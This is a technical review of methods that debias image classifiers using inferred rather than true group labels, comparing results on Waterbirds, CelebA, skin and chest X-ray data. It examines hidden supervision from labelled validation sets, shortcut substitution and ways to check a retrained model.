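*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) tests one debiasing method with groups of varying quality. The main detector flags images that the model never classifies correctly during training. A simpler version flags images that the model misclassifies at a single point in training. The debiasing method then blends flagged images with unflagged ones, and a small network learns the proportions that make the blends hardest to classify.

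The experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object, where each kind usually had its own type of image corruption, such as blur. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set.

| Aligned share of training data | Ordinary training | Random groups | Errors at one point | Full history | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| 98% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
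| 99% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 49.0% |

Even random groups beat ordinary training, because blending images helps whichever images the method blends. At 98%, random groups account for more than a third of the detector's apparent gain. Comparing only with ordinary training therefore counts some of the debiasing method's gain as the detector's.

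The detector's groups still gave about four fifths of the improvement that true groups gave over random ones, even though its labels were poor. Morerio and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.59 for the history detector when 99.5% of images are aligned. They also report 0.37 for random groups at 95%, which is far too high for conflicting images alone. It fits the average of the F1 scores for aligned and conflicting images if half of all images are flagged at random. If the reported scores are such averages, the detector's F1 score for conflicting images at 99.5% was only about 0.2.

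### Whether recall matters more than precision

In August 2026, Kumar used the images flagged by blurring to retrain a Waterbirds classifier. Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged images and gave the four groups equal weight in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Detector's groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
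| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the improvement that true labels gave. The detector had flagged almost twice as many images as there were conflicting ones. Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, because extra weight on an aligned image does little harm, while a conflicting image that the detector misses gets no extra weight.

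The small losses on aligned images support the first half of this argument. But the experiment has only one level of precision and one of recall, so it can't show which matters more.

Comparing the two conflicting groups suggests the opposite. Recall was about 70% for both, but precision differed. Kumar's figures imply that 51% of the flagged waterbirds were conflicting, compared with 34% of the flagged landbirds. Waterbirds on land got 82% of the improvement that true labels gave, and landbirds on water got 27%.

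Class balance could also explain this difference. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but the method gives them half of the total training weight, which could improve accuracy on waterbirds on land even without a detector. The table shows each conflicting group's share of the training weight, calculated from Kumar's counts.

| Group | Ordinary training | Random flags | Kumar's flags | True groups |
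|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 13.2% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 25% |

A model retrained with random flags would show how much of the gain came from balancing the classes. Kumar does not report one.

Under this weighting scheme, precision affects a group's weight more than recall does. Halving the false alarms among landbirds would raise the share of landbirds on water from 8.8% to about 13%. Finding every landbird on water, with the same number of false alarms, would raise it only to 10.5%. Perfect recall would also let the model learn from 184 different images instead of 130.

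Two other studies also suggest that precision matters. Ciranni and colleagues compared group DRO on all of the biased model's errors with group DRO on only those with unusually high loss. The filter can only remove images, so it can't increase recall. On Waterbirds it made no clear difference (90.3% without it and 90.8% with it). On the faces, where only 0.5% of the images conflict, accuracy on conflicting images was 71.4% without the filter and 74.7% with it. The standard deviation on the faces was as high as 2.4 points over three runs, so this result is suggestive at most.

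Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their loss-history method, TAB, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it found 41% of the conflicting images in each. They report that conflicting images made up 66% of the rebalanced data on Waterbirds and 9% on CelebA. Half of the rebalanced data comes from the larger clusters, so the 66% probably describes only the added copies. Despite the equal recall, worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

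Kumar's result also comes from a single training run. The overall and group accuracies imply that the worst group has about 640 test images, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, far too small to explain the 23.5-point gain. The 5-point shortfall from the result with true labels is less certain, because a second run could change both results.

### Labelled validation data as hidden supervision

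Many methods described as needing no group labels use none in training but do use them in validation, when developers choose settings and decide when to stop training. Tsirigotis and colleagues list worst-group accuracies that show how much using group labels in validation helps.

| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 72.6% | 47.2% |
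| Ordinary training | Validation | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Labelled validation data alone improved ordinary training by 14 points on Waterbirds and 31 on CelebA. Compared with ordinary training that also used this data, Just Train Twice did no better on Waterbirds and about 3 points better on CelebA. The figures come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little, but most of the detector's apparent benefit came from the validation labels. Kumar's 80.8% is also lower than the 86.7% from ordinary training with labelled validation data.

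Without group labels, developers usually choose the model with the highest average validation accuracy. This favours biased models if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Suppose 95% of the validation images are aligned. A biased model that is right on 98% of aligned images and 40% of conflicting images averages 95.1%. A less biased model that is right on 94% of aligned images and 80% of conflicting images averages 93.3%, so the developer rejects it.

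Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that early stopping can make this worse. As their Waterbirds model learned to classify more conflicting images correctly, its accuracy on aligned images temporarily fell, and so did its average accuracy. A rule that stops training at the best average accuracy can therefore stop before the model has unlearned the correlation.

They tested several methods and chose their settings by average validation accuracy. They reweighted the Waterbirds validation set to match the training data, because the official set lacks the spurious correlation and would have leaked group information.

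| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 37.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 37.0% |
| TAB | 55.9% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO with true labels | 68.5% | 85.7% |

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice no longer did better than ordinary training when its setting was chosen by average accuracy. Its best setting would have scored about 60%, or 1.36 times the score of the chosen one, a ratio that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the "price of unawareness". The settings they tried averaged 49.6%, so choosing one at random would have worked better than choosing by average accuracy.

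The results in this table are lower partly because the researchers used a smaller network and only 15% of CelebA's training images, but the differences between papers are still large. MaskTune, which hides the parts of each image that a model relied on and then trains the model further, scored 35.7% on Waterbirds here but is listed at 86.4% in the comparison by Tsirigotis and colleagues.

Group labels can also influence a method indirectly, through the choice of its settings. Morerio and colleagues report Waterbirds test results for five values of one setting. Accuracy on conflicting images ranges from 82.3% to 87.7%, and the headline result uses the best value. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) criticise other methods for tuning on labelled validation data. Their method clusters features from an early layer of the network and trains the clusters within a class to resemble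 each other. They set the limit on variation within clusters by a grid search, and the best value ranges from 0.003 to 0.06 depending on the dataset. A grid search needs a score to rank the values, and users without group labels would need a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

The same caution applies to methods that don't retrain the model. Whenever the model classifies an image, Vitry and colleagues suppress the concepts that their gradient method flags. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. They scored the concepts without group labels, but supported their 0.55 cut-off by checking the flagged concepts against known bird and background areas.

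### Choosing settings without group labels

One solution is to use a method with fewer settings that a developer could get wrong. TAB adds none to those of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it achieved almost half of the improvement that group DRO achieved with true group labels, but on CelebA it achieved only a tenth.

Tsirigotis and colleagues instead replace the missing group labels in the validation set with the predictions of a deliberately limited model. They sort the validation images by true class and that model's prediction. With two classes, this gives four cells, two of which contain the limited model's errors. A candidate model's score is its average accuracy over the cells, or its accuracy in the worst cell when there are few classes. A candidate that relies on the background does badly in the cells containing the limited model's errors, so its score is low even though its accuracy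 over all images is high.

With this score, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels in training or validation. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.5 and 3.7 points. Just Train Twice with labelled validation data does about as well on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA.

The score's quality depends on the limited model. In a search over settings on corrupted object photographs, the score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on group-balanced test data. When the researchers used a conventionally trained network as the limited model, the correlation fell to 0.69. If such a network memorises the training data, the score approaches average accuracy.

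A more basic weakness is that training and validation both rely on the same limited model. If most of its errors are on blurry photographs, training will emphasise blurry photographs and the validation score will rise as the classifier improves on them, while its failure on wolves on grass can go unnoticed.

The table brings together the Waterbirds results. The baselines differ so much that the gains are not comparable between rows.

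| Study | Quality of inferred labels | Ordinary | Inferred groups | True groups | How the authors chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciranni and colleagues, group DRO version | 89% of images marked correctly | 62.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | No validation set, but headline uses the best guidance strength |
| Morerio and colleagues | Measured only on object photographs | 72.6% | 87.7% | 91.4% | Headline uses the value with the best test results |
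| Tsirigotis and colleagues | Not measured directly | 72.6% | 86.1% | 91.4% | Limited model's predictions |
| Kumar | Recall 70%, precision 37% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% | Fixed blur, same training length for all models |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Recall 41% | 44.9% | 55.9% | 68.5% | Average validation accuracy |

### Image clusters in place of demographic groups

Medical images can have many sources of error, whereas Waterbirds has one planted correlation. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cluster medical images by their embeddings and give the clusters to existing fairness methods in place of demographic groups. They choose the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion, which needs no group labels. They used two collections of skin images and one of mammograms.

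They compared each method trained on clusters with the same method trained on true demographic labels, and measured AUROC in groups defined by sex, age or skin type. The table shows averages over seven ways of dividing the patients, five of which come from one skin dataset. The gap is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst groups.

| Fairness method | Lowest AUROC, true labels | Lowest AUROC, clusters | Gap, true labels | Gap, clusters |
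|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairDi | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| SWAD | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| FEBS | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| FIS | 0.821 | 0.827 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| FaMI | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.095 | 0.106 |

Clusters did better than true demographic labels for five of the six methods. For FaMI, which tries to remove group information from the embedding, the gap widened. Ordinary training had a lowest AUROC of 0.821 and a gap of 0.105. Three of the methods did not improve on that AUROC even with true labels, so true labels are a weak baseline for those methods.

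Masroor and colleagues explain the improvement with a proof. If every demographic group consists of whole clusters, each group's average loss is a weighted average of its clusters' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst cluster. Reducing the worst cluster's loss therefore lowers the upper limit on every group's average loss.

Their own clusters don't meet this condition. In the main skin dataset, each of the seven clusters was between 39% and 70% men, so neither men nor women are a group made up of whole clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 50 men and 50 women, and the classifier is wrong on 20 of the men and none of the women. The cluster's error rate is 20%, but the men's is 40%.

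The clusters differed much more in the share of lesions that were malignant, from none in one cluster to 66% in another. Perhaps the methods succeeded because they emphasized difficult images from every demographic group. That would be a benefit, but it would not mean that the clusters had identified disadvantaged patients. The main comparison also reports performance only for demographic groups, so it does not show whether performance improved in the worst cluster.

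### Retraining on chest X-ray group A10

Bissoto and colleagues retrained their chest X-ray classifier using A10, a group they had discovered. It had the second-lowest accuracy, and they had noticed pacemakers in many of its images. They labelled each image as inside or outside A10 and ran group DRO, with these inferred labels as the only group labels for training and for choosing settings.

They then tested the model on pacemaker cases, using 200 test images that other researchers had annotated for pacemakers. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test is fairly clean because the pacemaker labels played no part in training or tuning. It also shows whether the model improved for patients with a recognisable trait, not just on the slice the detector found.

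However, the improvement may be due to chance. If all 200 images showed pacemakers and half of these patients had enlarged hearts, the 3.2-point improvement would be about six more correct answers. Retraining might, for example, have corrected 13 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. If retraining had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Bissoto and colleagues give no confidence interval and no result for training with true pacemaker labels.

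It is also unclear whether the original model performed worse on either group than on the test set as a whole. Its balanced accuracy, the measure used to judge the retraining, was 70% on both the whole test set and the pacemaker cases, and about 76% in A10, although ordinary accuracy in A10 was low. The classifier might also have improved by answering "enlarged heart" more often, which a lower decision threshold could achieve without retraining.

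### How repairing one failure can worsen another

A classifier can have more than one shortcut available. If debiasing stops it from using one, it may rely more on another. Li and colleagues named this the "Whac-A-Mole" problem in a 2023 paper, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Suppose that 95% of photographs of wolves and huskies show the animal against its usual background. Most huskies wear collars and most wolves don't, and 90% of the photographs fit this pattern. Among the wolves alone, or the huskies alone, background and collar are unrelated.

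| Photographs | Share | Correct using background | Correct using collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual collar | 85.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Usual background, unusual collar | 9.5% | Yes | No |
| Unusual background, usual collar | 4.5% | No | Yes |
| Unusual background, unusual collar | 0.5% | No | No |

A detector finds the photographs with unusual backgrounds, and retraining gives them enough weight that the background no longer predicts the animal. The collar still predicts it, so the new model may use the collar instead. If it does, it is now right on the 4.5% of photographs with an unusual background and a usual collar, but wrong on the 9.5% with a usual background and an unusual collar, which the old model got right.

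An audit by background would miss this harm because the new model is 90% accurate on both usual and unusual backgrounds. The original gap has disappeared, but average accuracy has dropped from 95% to 90%. The detector would not have reported the group that is now worse off, because the old model did well on it.

Real debiasing results can vary in a similar way. Aslam and colleagues tried six debiasing methods on face classifiers, using two network designs and three datasets, then repeated their audit, which uses predefined groups instead of a detector. Worst-group accuracy rose in 20 of the 36 combinations, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 6. With one network, varying the lighting and quality of the training images raised worst-group accuracy from 71.4% to 77.4% on one dataset but lowered it from 74.2% to 71.4% on another.

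The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy can shrink by more than worst-group accuracy improves. In one of their experiments, group DRO cut the gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 6.8 points. The other 2.9 points came from a fall in overall accuracy.

Many of these changes may be noise. A worst-group accuracy of 65.9% is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 44, and 77.4% with 24 out of 31. In groups of that size, one face changes the accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Aslam and colleagues also used only one random seed. They used the same group definitions for debiasing and checking, so the repeat audit could not reveal new failures outside those groups.

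### Checking a retrained model

Good performance on the detector's own groups doesn't prove that debiasing worked, because training targeted those groups and the group labels may be wrong. In Kumar's flagged set, 63% of the images were aligned, so a model could score 63% on that set while getting every conflicting image wrong.

New images from the same groups would reveal overfitting, but they would not reveal the collar problem or correct the detector's mistakes. A more informative check has several parts:

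1. Compare the old and new models on new images, including cases that the old model classified correctly.
2. Measure accuracy in groups that training did not use, such as demographic groups when training used clusters.
3. Run a detector again on the new model, because its failures may lie elsewhere.
4. Obtain true labels for a sample of cases and measure the gap in the group that debiasing was supposed to help.

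Masroor and colleagues did the second and Bissoto and colleagues the fourth. Neither check requires true labels for the training data.

A detector can reduce the number of images that need to be labelled. Among Kumar's flagged images, 37% were conflicting, so labelling about 270 of them would yield 100 conflicting examples, whereas random sampling would require labelling 2,000. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 8 points. But these examples would represent only the conflicting images that the detector can find. Only 1.6% of the unflagged images were conflicting, so finding 100 that the detector missed would require labelling about 6,100.

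### Acting on imperfect labels or waiting

Developers who wait for group labels before debiasing may never get them, because the law forbids collecting them, the budget is too small or the people concerned decline to give them. Meanwhile, a classifier that fails on 43% of a group keeps failing. On Waterbirds, even very imprecise labels led to large improvements. Debiasing also seems to do little harm when there is no strong spurious correlation to remove. On an ordinary set of object photographs, Ciranni and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.2% with their method and 83.3% without it, and Morerio and colleagues measured 94.0% and 92.9%. Developers can also compare the retrained model with the old one and discard it if it is worse.

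There is a case for waiting, because most of this evidence comes from datasets with one known correlation, where researchers could check whether they had succeeded. On CelebA, the best method without group labels in the comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reached 40%, while true labels gave 86%. A team with only inferred labels could not measure such a shortfall. It might report that the gap in its detected group had closed, stop looking for the real group and release a model that works worse for people outside the detected group. For a chest X-ray classifier, sending doubtful cases to a specialist or adjusting the threshold may be safer than retraining on a group that nobody can explain.

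The case for acting on a detector's groups is strongest in experiments, because a developer can discard a retrained model before anyone depends on it. The argument for waiting applies mainly to release. A few hundred true group labels would often cost much less than annotating the training data, and a team could use them to check whether the intended group had benefited. Without them, the team can't tell whether retraining reduced the errors or only moved them to another group.
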